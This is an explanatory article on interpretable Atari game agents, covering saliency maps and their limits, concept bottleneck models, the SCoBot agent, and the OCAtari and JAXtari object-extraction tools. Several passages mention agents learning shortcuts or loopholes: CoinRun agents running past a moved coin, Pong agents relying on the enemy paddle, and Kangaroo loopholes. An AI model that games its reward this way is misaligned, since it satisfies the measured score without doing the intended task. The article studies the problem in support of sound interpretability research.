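# Object-centric representations and concept bottlenecks for interpretable Atari agents

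## What saliency maps leave out, and the idea of a concept bottleneck

An interpretable Atari agent is a program that learns to play an Atari video game and whose decisions a person can read. Most programs that learn these games are not interpretable. They pass the screen's pixels through a neural network with a million or more adjustable numbers, which outputs a joystick move. Researchers have usually tried to explain such programs after training with saliency maps, which are pictures that mark the input pixels with the most effect on the output. A newer line of work changes the program itself, so that it turns the screen into a list of named objects (paddle, ball, enemy), computes relations between them, such as distances, and chooses its move from those numbers alone. The main example is the Successive Concept Bottleneck Agent (SCoBot), which Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024)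 presented in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*.

### Learning to play from a score

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each step the agent receives a state, which describes the current situation, and picks an action. It then gets a reward and a new state. The agent's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each action in a given state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward, usually counting later rewards a little less than immediate ones.

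Atari games fit this scheme well because they keep score. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) describes software that runs Atari 2600 games in an emulator and presents each one as a reinforcement learning problem. The state is the screen, 160 pixels wide and 210 high, in 128 colours. The 18 actions are nine joystick positions, each with or without the button. The reward is typically the change in score since the last frame, and an episode runs from the reset to the end of the game. The environment also exposes the console's 128 bytes of working memory. In Pong, where two paddles bat a ball back and forth, the agent gets +1 when the ball passes the enemy and −1 when it passes the agent.

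A pixel agent's neural network takes screen images as input. It usually receives the last four frames, because a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving. Each frame is grey and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. Three convolutional layers detect local patterns in the frames, and a further layer combines these patterns into a number for each action.

Many of the agents in this literature learn with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the method that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. Training alternates between playing and learning. The agent plays a fixed number of steps with its current policy, and the algorithm then makes several passes over that batch of play. For each move it estimates an advantage A, which is how much better things went after the move than the network had forecast. Moves with a positive advantage become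 more probable and moves with a negative one less so. The danger is that repeated passes over the same data push the policy so far that play collapses. PPO therefore tracks the ratio r between the new and the old probability of each move, and maximises the average of

min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where "clip" holds r inside a narrow band and ε is a small number such as 0.2. Once a good move has become 20% more probable, the algorithm gains nothing by pushing it further on that batch. Taking the minimum means that the formula ignores changes outside the band when they would improve the objective, and still counts them when they make it worse.

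Points in Pong and points in Kangaroo are not comparable, so papers rescale them. The common formula, which van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) used in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, is:

human-normalised score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

On the human-normalized scale, random play scores 0 and the human reference scores 100, so an agent's score can depend a good deal on which human reference is used. The pixel agent that Delfosse and colleagues trained with PPO averaged 16.4 points in Pong. Its normalized score is 105 with their reference values (random −20.7, human 14.6), but would be 124 with the human score of 9.3 from van Hasselt and colleagues. The difference is much larger in Boxing, where the same kind of agent averaged 90.3 points. Its normalized score is about 2,150 with the human score of 4.3 that Delfosse and colleagues list, and about 750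 with the 12.1 in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026).

Scores also depend on test conditions. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) documented how far evaluation methods had diverged between papers. The newer version of the environment repeats the agent's previous action at random a quarter of the time, so that an agent can't rely on a memorised sequence of moves. Delfosse and colleagues trained pixel agents with PPO on both versions. In Kangaroo, the agents averaged 13,297 points on the old version and 790 on the new one, which also differs in a few other settings. Normalised scores therefore allow fair comparisons between agents within one paper, but only rough comparisons across papers.

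### How a saliency map works

To make a saliency map, one disturbs part of the image and measures how much the network's output changes. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, did this by blurring. They take a frame I, blur a small patch around one point to get I′, and run both through the network. The saliency of that point is

S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

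where π stands for the network's raw action scores before it converts them to probabilities. If blurring the ball changes the scores a lot, the ball is salient. They repeat this for every fifth pixel in each direction and lay the result over the frame as a coloured glow. Other methods skip the blurring and compute the gradient, meaning how fast the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM, a widely used tool, takes the gradient at one of the convolutional layers instead of at the pixels. Some methods find whole objects by matching them against templates, as *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, and mark those.

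Saliency maps can be useful. Greydanus and colleagues added "hint pixels" at the top of the screen that showed an expert's next move, and trained some agents with real hints and others with random ones. Nobody could tell the agents apart by watching them play, but the maps revealed the difference because they lit up over the real hints. They then showed Breakout videos to 31 students. Without maps, 48% thought the hint-reading agent had the more robust strategy and 35% chose the other agent. With maps, 26% chose the hint-reading agent and 58% chose the other.

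The test was favourable, though, because the hints sat in a part of the screen where nothing else could explain the glow. In ordinary play a map marks things that any competent player would attend to, and a glow over the ball does not tell you what the agent does with the ball. The agent could be moving toward it, moving away from it, or using it to predict something else. Delfosse and colleagues object that the map gives the importance of an input without the reason for it. One of the Pong maps in the 2017 paper glowed over the agent's own paddle and hardly at all over the ball. The paper's explanation is that the ball and the opponent move deterministically, so the agent had learned a fixed series of moves. That may well be right, but the map doesn't show it. The paper concludes that researchers will need many techniques to understand the "how" and "why" of a policy.

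Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) published the main criticism two years later, in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They collected 46 claims about agents that 11 papers had based on saliency maps, and found that only three came with further experimental evidence. In their own experiments, the maps often did not match the ideas people read into them. They recommended using saliency maps to explore hypotheses, not to explain behaviour.

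The researchers ran those experiments on rebuilt versions of two games whose internal state they could edit. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks, and strong agents dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. Saliency maps highlight the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. But when the researchers mirrored the wall, the highlight did not move with the tunnel. The map may still have been right, if the agent had only learned about a tunnel in one place and people had misread the map. The maps are harder to defend in Amidar, a game in the style of Pac-Man. The score display was often as salient as the player's figure, so the researchers altered the displayed score in four ways. Play got worse by differing amounts, but the saliency of the score stayed much the same. The correlation between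 lost reward and changed saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, so the maps cannot explain why the agent played well or badly.

These were two games and one type of network, but the underlying difficulty remains. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, point out that nobody can confirm that a heatmap shows a deep network's true reason, because nobody knows the true reason. They therefore rebuild the Atari console as a fully known system on which to test explanation methods. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes past use of the maps in reinforcement learning as mainly exploratory, and tries to make them more systematic by measuring how attention patterns develop.

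This gap is most serious when an agent has learned a shortcut, a cue that works in training because it correlates with the right one but fails when the correlation breaks. Delfosse and colleagues cite CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin, agents ran past it to the end. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had required the same behaviour in training, so a high score couldn't show which goal an agent had learned. A saliency map may not help if both cues are on the screen and it highlights both. This happened in Pong, where the maps looked sensible even though the agents could no longer return the ball once the enemy's paddle was invisible.

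### Predicting through named concepts

Another response is to build the model with a concept bottleneck, a layer of human-readable, named quantities through which all information must pass before the model decides. The idea goes back at least to 2009, when researchers used it to recognise faces and animals, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate than those early models. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived it for modern image classifiers. Its model has two parts. A function g maps the input x, such as a knee X-ray, to a list c of named concepts, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint space. A function f then maps the concepts to the output y, the severity of the arthritis. The prediction is f(g(x)), so f never receives the image.

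Training such a model requires examples in which people have labelled the concepts as well as the answer. The method resizes a layer of an ordinary network so that it has one unit per concept, and adds a training penalty that pulls each unit toward the value of its concept. On X-rays, with ten concepts, the best bottleneck models had a slightly lower error than the standard network (0.418 against 0.441, on a severity scale from 0 to 3). On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour, the best bottleneck model got 19.9% wrong, compared with 17.5% for the standard network. The versions that learned f and g separately got about 24% wrong.

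The bottleneck lets a person intervene on the concepts. If a radiologist sees that the "bone spur" is an artefact of the image, she can overwrite that number and let f recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with their true values, and correcting two of the ten cut the X-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. This works because f has no other source of information. If one adds a side channel from the image to the output, the model may keep using the bone spur after the radiologist has deleted it. Each number must also measure the concept it is labelled with. In one X-ray model, trained with too little weight on matching the concepts, substituting the correct values made the predictions slightly worse.

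A bottleneck gives only partial protection against shortcuts. The same paper includes a test in which each bird species appeared against its own kind of background during training, and the researchers then shuffled the backgrounds. The standard network got the species wrong 63% of the time, and the bottleneck models 48 to 50%. The part that recognises concepts still uses the whole picture, so it can still pick up on the background. The paper warns that the benefit depends on which concepts one chooses. In a game, the misleading cue may itself be a named object, and then the bottleneck doesn't stop the agent from using it, though it does list the cue where a person can find and remove it.

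### Why games need relations

A list of single properties, such as black wings, goes a long way in naming a bird, whatever else is in the photograph, but not in playing a game. A Pong player can't work out where to move from the height of the paddle or the ball alone, and needs the difference between the two. Delfosse and colleagues therefore added relational concepts, which are numbers that a known formula computes from one or more objects, such as the vertical distance between paddle and ball, or the speed of the ball.

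The newest evidence that this matters comes from *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping group at TU Darmstadt. It gives the example of Asterix, where the player collects items such as cauldrons. The screen coordinates of a cauldron five pixels to the player's right change with the player's position, so an agent that works from coordinates has to learn the same response again for each position. The group trained the same network on 13 games with two kinds of object data. With screen coordinates, it reached an aggregate human-normalised score of 54, below a pixel agent's 69. With positions and speeds measured relative to the player, it reached 110. The network is a transformer, which is no easier to interpret than a pixel agent, so the result supports using relations as input but doesn't address interpretability.

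Relational concepts also differ from the concepts in the X-ray model in how they are computed. The X-ray network learns to estimate "bone spur" and may get it wrong, whereas the distance between two objects comes from a subtraction that somebody wrote down. Koh and colleagues would call this feature engineering, the older practice of computing inputs with hand-written functions. Its advantage is that the meaning of the number is clear, provided that the object positions are correct.

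A SCoBot goes from image to objects to relations to action. An extractor turns the last few frames into a list of objects with their properties. In the 2024 experiments, this list came from OCAtari, a tool that reads it out of the running game. Fixed formulas turn the list into relations. A small neural network learns with PPO to choose actions from the relations, and the researchers then copy it into a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no tests on single numbers that a person can follow. Someone who dislikes the tree's rules can remove an object, a relation or an action and train the agent again. Experiments are needed to test whether this gives more reliable insight than a saliency map and whether the corrections hold up when the game changes. They are also needed to measure any loss in score, any added computing time, and any hours people spend naming objects and deciding which relations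 count.

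## Extracting a list of objects from an Atari game

The distance between a paddle and a ball can be computed accurately only if both positions are accurate. In the SCoBot experiments, the positions came from OCAtari, an open-source Python tool that runs on top of the Arcade Learning Environment. It can list objects either by vision extraction, which finds them in the picture by their colour and position, or by RAM extraction, which computes them from the console's 128 bytes of memory.

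### What the list contains

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, in *OCAtari*, the 2024 work that introduced the tool, print the whole list for one frame of Kangaroo. In this game a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to reach her child while monkeys get in her way. The list has 18 entries, among them these:

| Object | Position (x, y) | Width × height |
|---|---|---|
| Player | 65, 141 | 8 × 24 |
| Child | 121, 12 | 8 × 15 |
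| Enemy (a monkey) | 152, 109 | 6 × 15 |
| Projectile | 61, 65 | 2 × 3 |
| Platform (the lowest of three) | 16, 172 | 128 × 4 |
| Scale (the lowest of three ladders) | 132, 132 | 8 × 35 |
| Score | 129, 183 | 15 × 7 |

Positions refer to an object's top left corner, and y increases from the top of the screen to the bottom. Knowing this, a person can work out the situation without seeing the picture. The kangaroo's feet are at y = 141 + 24 = 165, seven pixels above the lowest platform, so she is probably in mid-jump. The ladder she needs is 67 pixels to her right, and the child is at the top of the screen.

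OCAtari's developers decided game by game which objects get their own class, without a general test for what counts as an object, and wrote the rules that find them. Each entry in the resulting list has a class name, a position and a size, and vision extraction also returns the colour as RGB values. A list contains no speeds because it covers a single frame.

Four of the 18 Kangaroo entries belong to the heads-up display rather than the game world: the score, the timer and two icons for remaining lives. OCAtari's "hud" setting includes or omits them. An agent that never receives the score can't depend on it, whereas saliency maps left that dependence uncertain in the Amidar experiments of Atrey and colleagues. But omitting the display also removes useful information in games where the right move can depend on a fuel gauge or a countdown.

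### Finding objects by colour

Vision extraction works well on Atari games because their graphics are simple. The emulator draws from a fixed palette, with no lighting or camera noise, so a paddle has exactly the same colour in every frame.

In Pong, the agent's paddle is green, the enemy's is orange-brown and the ball is nearly white. To find the agent's paddle, the program selects every pixel with that exact green, groups neighbouring ones into a patch and draws the smallest rectangle that encloses it. The rectangle's corner and sides give x, y, width and height. Pong displays each side's score in the same colour as its paddle, so the program also checks position. A green patch in the strip at the top is a score, and one in the playing field is a paddle. In Kangaroo, size can distinguish a platform 128 pixels wide and 4 high from a ladder 8 wide and 35 high.

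Someone has to write these rules for every class in every game. They are also brittle, since a colour filter for a green paddle finds nothing if the paddle turns red. Scanning every whole frame for each class is slow, which matters when an agent trains on millions of frames.

### Finding objects in memory

The alternative is to read the numbers in the console's memory from which the game draws its picture. *Learning to Play* (2026) gives the size of this memory as 128 bytes and that of a typical cartridge as 2 to 4 kilobytes. A byte holds a whole number from 0 to 255, which is enough for any coordinate on the screen. The position of the Pong ball is therefore probably stored in two of the 128 bytes, but nothing in the memory indicates which two.

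The developers first used vision extraction to find which bytes of RAM might store object positions. While an agent played the game, a program recorded, for every frame, the 128 bytes of RAM and the object positions found by vision extraction. It then computed the correlation between each byte and each coordinate. In Pong, the coordinates are the ball's x and y and each paddle's vertical position, which gives 4 × 128 = 512 correlations. Most are near zero, and the few high ones identify the candidate bytes.

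A byte can correlate strongly with an object's position without controlling it. The enemy paddle in Pong follows the ball, so the byte for the paddle's height also rises and falls with the ball's height. A byte may also be a leftover copy that the game never reads again. In the next stage, the developers therefore write a new number into a byte while the game runs and look at what moves. If the ball jumps and the paddles stay put, the byte controls the ball. The OCAtari documentation lists scripts for both stages, with names such as "Find Correlation", "Causative RAM" and "Alter RAM while playing".

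The last step is to convert bytes into screen positions. Suppose the ball's byte is 109 when vision extraction finds the ball at x = 60, and 110 when the ball is at x = 61. Then x = byte − 49, and the developers write that formula into the tool. Other bytes may determine whether an object is on the screen or which of several shapes it has, and each needs its own rule.

This last step separates OCAtari from AtariARI, an earlier tool that Anand and colleagues published in 2019. AtariARI labels which byte holds which quantity in a number of games, an idea OCAtari's developers borrowed. But the labels don't convert a raw number into a screen position, or combine several numbers into an object with a class and a size. They also miss things the game stores in bulk. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that AtariARI has 6 labelled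 variables for Pong, 10 for Breakout and 14 for Space Invaders. The paper's own estimates are about 5 for Pong, 15 to 25 for Breakout and more than 40 for Space Invaders. AtariARI has fewer variables for the last two because the layouts of the brick wall and the alien grid span several bytes for each labelled variable.

### How accurate RAM extraction is

The 2024 OCAtari paper grades RAM extraction by comparing it with vision extraction on the same frames. For each game, several agents, some random and some trained, played 500 frames each. The mix of agents matters because a player pressing random buttons seldom gets far, so the objects of later stages would never come up. An object from memory counts as correct if vision extraction finds the same object within 5 pixels of it. The score is the F1, which combines two fractions:

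precision = matched objects / all objects listed from memory

recall = matched objects / all objects found on the screen

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the screen shows 10 objects and the memory list has 11, of which 9 match, precision is 82%, recall is 90% and F1 is 86%. RAM extraction averaged about 94% in the games the paper used to compare it with learned detectors. Detectors such as SPACE, a neural network that learns to pick out objects without labels, scored much lower, but RAM extraction has a large advantage because people specified where to look. It was also about 50 times as fast as vision extraction.

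These scores are good, but the test is lenient in two ways. First, it allows a five-pixel error in position. That is small for a kangaroo 24 pixels high, but a reported position can miss a 2-by-3-pixel projectile completely and still count as a match. Errors of that size would matter in a SCoBot, which may act on a difference of a few pixels. Second, the same team wrote both extractors, so anything that neither of them lists, such as the walls of a maze, cannot lower the score. An F1 of 94% therefore means that the two methods agree closely about the objects the team chose to include.

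The project also produced ODA, a dataset that pairs game frames with their object lists so that other researchers can train and test their own detectors. They can generate more of this data with the tool. The developers publish the random seeds used for the dataset and the measurements, and ask people to use the deterministic versions of the games when they repeat the tests.

### When memory and screen disagree

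Vision and RAM extraction can disagree even when both work correctly. The Atari 2600 can draw only a few moving objects on any one line of the screen, so programmers drew some of them only in every second frame. A person sees such an object flicker slightly. It is missing from every other frame, but its coordinates stay in memory throughout. When a monkey walks in front of a piece of fruit and covers it, vision extraction loses the fruit, but RAM extraction still lists both. When a game freezes the picture, for example after a lost life, the memory may already hold the next situation while the screen shows the old one.

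Each of these cases lowers the measured precision of RAM extraction when vision extraction is the reference. But if the list is meant to record the state of the game, RAM extraction is better, because the fruit behind the monkey still exists. A human player who had seen the fruit a moment earlier would also assume it was still there.

Extracting objects from memory becomes a problem when the memory holds something that no player could have seen or remembered, such as the position of an enemy that has not yet appeared. An agent that receives this information has an unfair advantage in any comparison with a pixel agent. Its behavior is also harder to understand. Its rule may be "move left if the enemy is closer than 20 pixels", but someone watching a video of the game would see it move left for no visible reason.

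Flickering alone gives object-based agents little advantage over pixel agents. Standard Atari preprocessing usually gives pixel agents the brighter value of each pixel from the last two frames, which fills in objects that flicker. Pixel agents have no similar fix for hidden positions or frozen screens.

### Which method to use

The developers recommend RAM extraction for training agents, and its speed alone is a strong reason to use it. Vision extraction takes 50 times as long and would take up much of any long training run. Switching to RAM extraction doesn't make training as a whole 50 times faster, though, because the emulator still has to run the game and draw every frame, even when the frames aren't needed.

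Vision extraction is better for determining what a player could have seen. It's also the only independent check on the memory formulas, and the developers needed its output to correlate with the RAM bytes. It fails when colours change or objects overlap. RAM extraction isn't affected by colour, but it depends on reading every byte correctly, and a mistake in one formula produces a wrong but plausible number. A sensible procedure is to train on the object list from RAM and spot-check it against the screen, particularly in a game that few people have used.

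Both methods rely on rules that people wrote separately for each game, so the agent does not learn to perceive objects itself. RAM extraction also would not work for a robot or a car, which has no equivalent of the Atari's 128 bytes of RAM to read. OCAtari supplies nearly perfect object data so that researchers can study how an agent uses it separately from the problem of learned perception.

### What the list leaves out

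OCAtari mostly treats fixed structure as background. Its object lists leave out walls and mazes, and in many games they also leave out platforms, though Kangaroo's list includes both platforms and ladders. In a maze game, an agent that works from the list receives the positions of its own figure and its pursuers but not the corridors between them. The listed positions are therefore the same whether a pursuer ten pixels away is about to catch the agent or is on the far side of a wall.

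An agent can still play well. If the maze never changes, it can learn by trial and error that certain coordinates are dead ends. *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (2026), which trains agents to reach chosen objects in a few rooms per game, even removes structure that OCAtari provides. To save running time, it drops platforms, ladders and other static objects because they are the same in every state. For each remaining object type, it reserves enough fixed places in the network's input for the largest number of objects that can occur, so the first monkey is always in the same place in the input. It encodes each x and each y coordinate as four numbers.

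Leaving walls out of the object list is a more serious problem when the agent is meant to be interpretable. The agent then learns about walls only through how it reacts to coordinates, so no named concept represents them and nobody can inspect or delete what it has learned. That knowledge also becomes wrong as soon as someone changes the layout.

The console's memory (RAM) doesn't always contain the position of every object. In Kangaroo, for example, the ladder positions are fixed in the program and never stored in RAM. RAM extraction can list the ladders only because someone entered their coordinates into the tool by hand. If the ladders moved, the tool would still report their old positions.

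Game coverage has improved since the 2024 paper, which lists 46 games for vision extraction and 44 for RAM extraction. *Object-Centric Atari Environments*, the page by Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues for the current software release (version 2.2.1), lists 55 games. One row marks 54 of them as complete, with BeamRider the only exception, and marks none as "only vision" or "only RAM". A second row covers a "slot" format, which presumably gives each object a fixed place. It marks 27 games as complete, 13 as RAM only and 3 as vision only, which leaves 12 without support.

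### JAXtari: rewriting the games

These extraction methods are necessary because the original games are closed programs from the 1970s and 1980s. Rewriting the games avoids the problem. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026), published in October 2026 by a group that included OCAtari's lead developers, presents new versions of 45 Atari games in JAX, a Python library whose programs can run entirely on a graphics processor (GPU). Object positions are ordinary variables in these versions, so they don't need to be extracted. They also don't need to be checked against the screen with an F1 score, because the program draws the screen from the same variables.

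JAXtari gives agents pictures, a flat list of object values, or both. The list deliberately includes only what appears on the screen. It leaves out internal quantities such as the countdown to an enemy's return, whereas extracting objects from RAM can let such hidden information through. Users can also edit the program, for example to move the ladders in Kangaroo, which makes JAXtari convenient for testing agents on changed games.

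JAXtari gets its speed from running thousands of copies of a game in parallel on one GPU. Each of the 15 benchmark games reaches at least a million steps per second. The fastest emulator-based alternatives, ALE-VectorEnv and EnvPool, reach at most 360,000 and 280,000 on a machine with 128 processor cores. With objects as input, simple games such as Pong and Freeway exceed 100 million steps per second, because JAXtari can skip drawing the frames. Without frames, about four times as many copies also fit into the GPU's memory.

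Training PPO for 100 million steps on a single A100, a data-centre GPU, took pixel agents 32 minutes on average and under an hour in every game. Agents with object input needed 8 minutes on average. The paper is inconsistent about the slowest game, giving "under seventeen minutes" in the main text and a maximum of 12 in the appendix. The same training takes many hours on the standard emulator. At the peak rates above, simulating 100 million steps would take less than two minutes, so most of the remaining time probably goes to learning. Researchers who want to remove a concept and retrain, as the SCoBot approach requires, can do so in minutes instead of hours.

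These times don't measure how well the agents play. The object agents used a plain two-layer network, sized to match the parameter count of the pixel network's first layers, and received raw object values rather than relations. Their learning curves differed more from the pixel agents' curves than the pixel agents' curves differed between JAXtari and the emulator.

### Is it still the same game?

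A rewritten game is useful as a stand-in only if an agent faces the same task in it. The developers checked this in four stages:

1. A language model read the official documentation and the original game manuals, and wrote a specification of the controls, the behaviour of each object and the scoring.
2. A second language model compared the new code with the specification. It looked for rules that the code lacked, and for code that matched no rule.
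3. People reviewed the findings and played the original beside the new version to settle doubtful cases.
4. The researchers trained PPO agents with identical settings on both versions and compared the learning curves.

Frostbite shows why the third stage is useful. The player hops across drifting ice floes to build an igloo from 15 blocks, and can reverse a floe's drift by giving up one block. The second model flagged code that let the player reverse floes without losing blocks once the igloo was complete. This looked like a bug, and the manuals do not mention such a rule, but a human tester tried it in the original game and found that a finished igloo cannot lose blocks there either.

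The fourth stage used JAXtari-15, a benchmark set of 15 games. It includes Pong and Breakout, shooters such as Seaquest, platform games such as Kangaroo, and Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are so rare that agents hardly ever find one. It leaves out board and gambling games. Over 10 million steps and three random seeds, the pixel agents' learning curves were similar in JAXtari and the emulator, and their final scores were of the same order of magnitude. Games that were easy in the emulator were also easy in JAXtari, Montezuma's Revenge and Skiing were hard in both, and agents found the same loopholes in Kangaroo.

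"The same order of magnitude" is a loose standard, as the paper acknowledges. JAXtari rewrites the games instead of emulating them, so it doesn't match the originals bit for bit. Timing, collisions and rare situations may differ slightly, and random events come from a different generator. Trained agents are so sensitive to such details that an agent trained on one version cannot simply be used on the other. JAXtari also lacks the difficulty settings of the original cartridges. Its training runs switched off the random repetition of actions that the newer Arcade Learning Environment uses, so its scores are not directly comparable with scores obtained under that rule. It covers 45 games, fewer than the 57 that researchers usually report, because rewriting a game takes far more work than running it in an emulator.

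Interpretable agents trained with OCAtari play the original game, but the object list they receive may contain errors. JAXtari provides an exact object list, but results from its rewritten game may not hold in the original. The published SCoBot results rest on OCAtari, so repeating them in JAXtari would require training the agents again.

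## Turning objects into relations the agent can act on

A SCoBot computes relations between objects, such as the height difference between paddle and ball, in a separate step after it obtains the objects and before it chooses a move. People write the formulas for these relations before training begins.

### The policy as a chain of functions

Delfosse and colleagues split the policy into three functions:

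s —ω→ Ω —μ_F→ Γ —ρ→ a

The state s is the last few frames of the game. The object extractor ω, here OCAtari, turns it into Ω, a list of objects with their properties. The relation extractor μ_F applies a set F of formulas to the objects and outputs Γ, a row of numbers. The action selector ρ takes these numbers and outputs the move a. As a single formula, the policy is

π(s) = ρ( μ_F( ω(s) ) )

The X-ray model of Koh and colleagues had one layer of named quantities. A SCoBot has two, Ω and Γ, hence "successive" in its name. It computes relations only from the objects in Ω and chooses its move using only the numbers in Γ, so a person can inspect or change what the agent works with at either layer.

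Each formula in F takes a fixed number of objects and returns a fixed number of values. The signed distance, for example, takes two objects and returns a horizontal and a vertical value. Once people have decided which objects each formula applies to, the length of Γ is the total number of values returned. F can also include the identity, which copies a property unchanged, so the action selector can use the ball's height as well as its distance from the paddle.

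In this arrangement, only ρ is learned. PPO first trains it as a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units, which a decision tree later copies. With 24 inputs and Pong's six actions, the network has about 6,000 parameters, compared with a million or more in a pixel agent. It is also easier to train because it doesn't have to discover objects, relations and a strategy all at once.

### The properties and the relations

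Each object in Ω has a class, such as "ball" or "enemy", and a position x, y. A SCoBot also keeps the object's position from the previous step, where a step is one decision by the agent and lasts several frames. The remaining properties are width, height, colour as RGB values and, where the game provides it, orientation, such as the direction a skier faces.

F contains these relations, where o₁ and o₂ are two objects:

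| Relation | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Signed distance | D_x = x₂ − x₁, D_y = y₂ − y₁ | How far o₂ is to the right of o₁, and how far below it |
| Euclidean distance | D_e = √(D_x² + D_y²) | The straight-line distance, without direction |
| Velocity | v_x = x_now − x_before, v_y = y_now − y_before | Movement since the last step, with direction |
| Speed | √(v_x² + v_y²) | Pixels moved per step |
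| Centre | ((x₁ + x₂)/2, (y₁ + y₂)/2) | The point halfway between two objects |
| Trajectory | Several readings, see below | Where an object's path leads relative to another object |
| Colour name | RGB values sorted into named web colours | For example "red" |
| k closest | Keeps the k objects of a class nearest to the player | A filter on the list |

The sign of a distance gives its direction. If D_y from paddle to ball is −20, the ball is 20 pixels higher and the paddle should probably go up. The Euclidean distance is the same whether the ball is above or below, so it doesn't show which way to move. When Delfosse and colleagues chose relations by hand for each of their nine games, they kept the signed distance in eight and the Euclidean distance in none. They also never kept the colour name, and they used the centre only in Skiing, where the player has to pass between two flags.

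The trajectory relation shows that a concept's name doesn't fix its meaning. Suppose the ball is at (100, 80) and moves 4 pixels right and 2 down per step, and the paddle is at (140, 120). One would want to know where the ball will cross the paddle's column, which is

y_ball + v_y × (x_paddle − x_ball) / v_x = 80 + 2 × 40 / 4 = 100

The paper calls the formula "landing point", which suggests this calculation, but describes it as an orthogonal projection of one object onto the other's path, which gives the point on the path nearest to that object. Here that point is (148, 104), behind the paddle and four pixels lower. Either number could help an agent, but a person who reads "trajectory" in a decision rule has to check the code to know which one it is. Both calculations also assume a straight path, so they are wrong whenever the ball is about to bounce off the top or bottom wall.

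### Fitting a changing number of objects into fixed places

A neural network needs the same number of inputs at every step, but the number of monkeys and projectiles changes. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting, 2024) describes a relation extractor that gives every relation a fixed place in Γ. A person sets the maximum number of objects per class in advance. At each step the extractor sorts the objects of a class by distance from the player, so "Monkey 1" is always the nearest monkey. It discards objects beyond the maximum and sets the relations of missing objects to zero.

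These rules can make the numbers hard to interpret. When a second monkey comes closer than the first, the values for Monkey 1 switch from one animal to the other, although neither has moved far. When the ball is absent between two points, its vertical distance from the paddle is 0, the same value as when the ball is level with the paddle. Both the agent and the reader have to use other numbers to tell these two situations apart.

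Pong makes a convenient small example. The following values are invented for illustration:

| Object | Position now | Position one step earlier | Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's paddle | 140, 120 | 140, 124 | 0, −4 |
| Ball | 100, 80 | 96, 78 | 4, 2 |
| Enemy's paddle | 16, 82 | 16, 80 | 0, 2 |

The positions, now and one step earlier, are 12 numbers and the velocities are 6. Three objects form three pairs, and each pair has a distance in x and in y, which adds 6 more:

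- player to ball: −40, −40
- player to enemy: −124, −38
- enemy to ball: 84, −2

The total is 24 numbers. Without the enemy, 14 remain: 8 for positions, 4 for velocities and 2 for the one remaining distance. Delfosse and colleagues kept these kinds of numbers for their guided Pong agent, the version for which people had removed concepts.

A person can see from this list that the ball is 40 pixels above the paddle and approaching, that the paddle is already moving up, and that the enemy's paddle is nearly level with the ball. The 12 velocities and distances add no information, since they are differences between the 12 positions. Seven of the 24 numbers never change during a game, because neither paddle can move sideways.

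The example is simpler than the actual software. According to Grandien and colleagues, the full set of relations includes each distance in both directions, so three objects have six distances, three of which repeat the other three with the sign reversed. For the trajectory relation, the full set also pairs each object with itself, which makes nine combinations.

### What happens in crowded games

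The number of pairs among n objects is n(n − 1)/2, so it grows roughly with the square of n. With the same kinds of numbers as in the Pong example, the total is

4n + 2n + n(n − 1) = n² + 5n

Three objects give 24 numbers. The Kangaroo frame from the OCAtari paper has 14 objects in the game world, which form 91 pairs and give 266 numbers. Adding the four display items raises the total to 414. Most of these numbers, such as the horizontal distance between the top platform and the lowest ladder, don't help the agent choose its next move.

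A long list gives training more chances to settle on an irrelevant number that happened to correlate with success, and the reader has to work out what each number refers to. Delfosse and colleagues give both difficulties as reasons for removing concepts. An individual decision isn't necessarily harder to follow, because a decision tree tests only a few numbers before choosing a move. Computing so many relations also takes time. The software computed them one after another on the processor, and training an agent with the full set took 21 hours in Kangaroo, about twice as long as for a pixel agent.

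The k-closest filter limits the growth. For the guided agents, Delfosse and colleagues set k to 2 in Kangaroo and Skiing and to 4 in Bowling and Freeway. In Freeway, where the agent has to cross a road, the list therefore never includes more than four cars. The filter suits games where danger is nearby, but an agent that has to plan a route across the whole road can't take a fifth car into account.

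### Why people write the formulas

Most concept bottleneck models learn their concepts from data. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these models, defines them as passing predictions through "intermediate, ideally human-understandable concepts". The definition says "ideally" because training doesn't guarantee that a learned unit measures only the concept it is named after. Suppose a network learned to estimate the distance to the ball. Training could make its output slightly higher whenever an enemy was near, because this helped the policy, and the error could be too small for anyone to notice. The policy would then get information about the enemy from a number labelled "distance to ball", even if the enemy were deleted from the list of concepts.

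A subtraction has no learned parameters, so training can't make it encode other information. If two screens have the same paddle and ball positions, D_y is the same on both, whatever else is happening. An earlier concept model for teams of agents had an optional layer that passed unnamed information to the part that chooses the action. Delfosse and colleagues left this layer out to prevent training from encoding hidden information there. Unlike that layer, the identity function copies only named properties.

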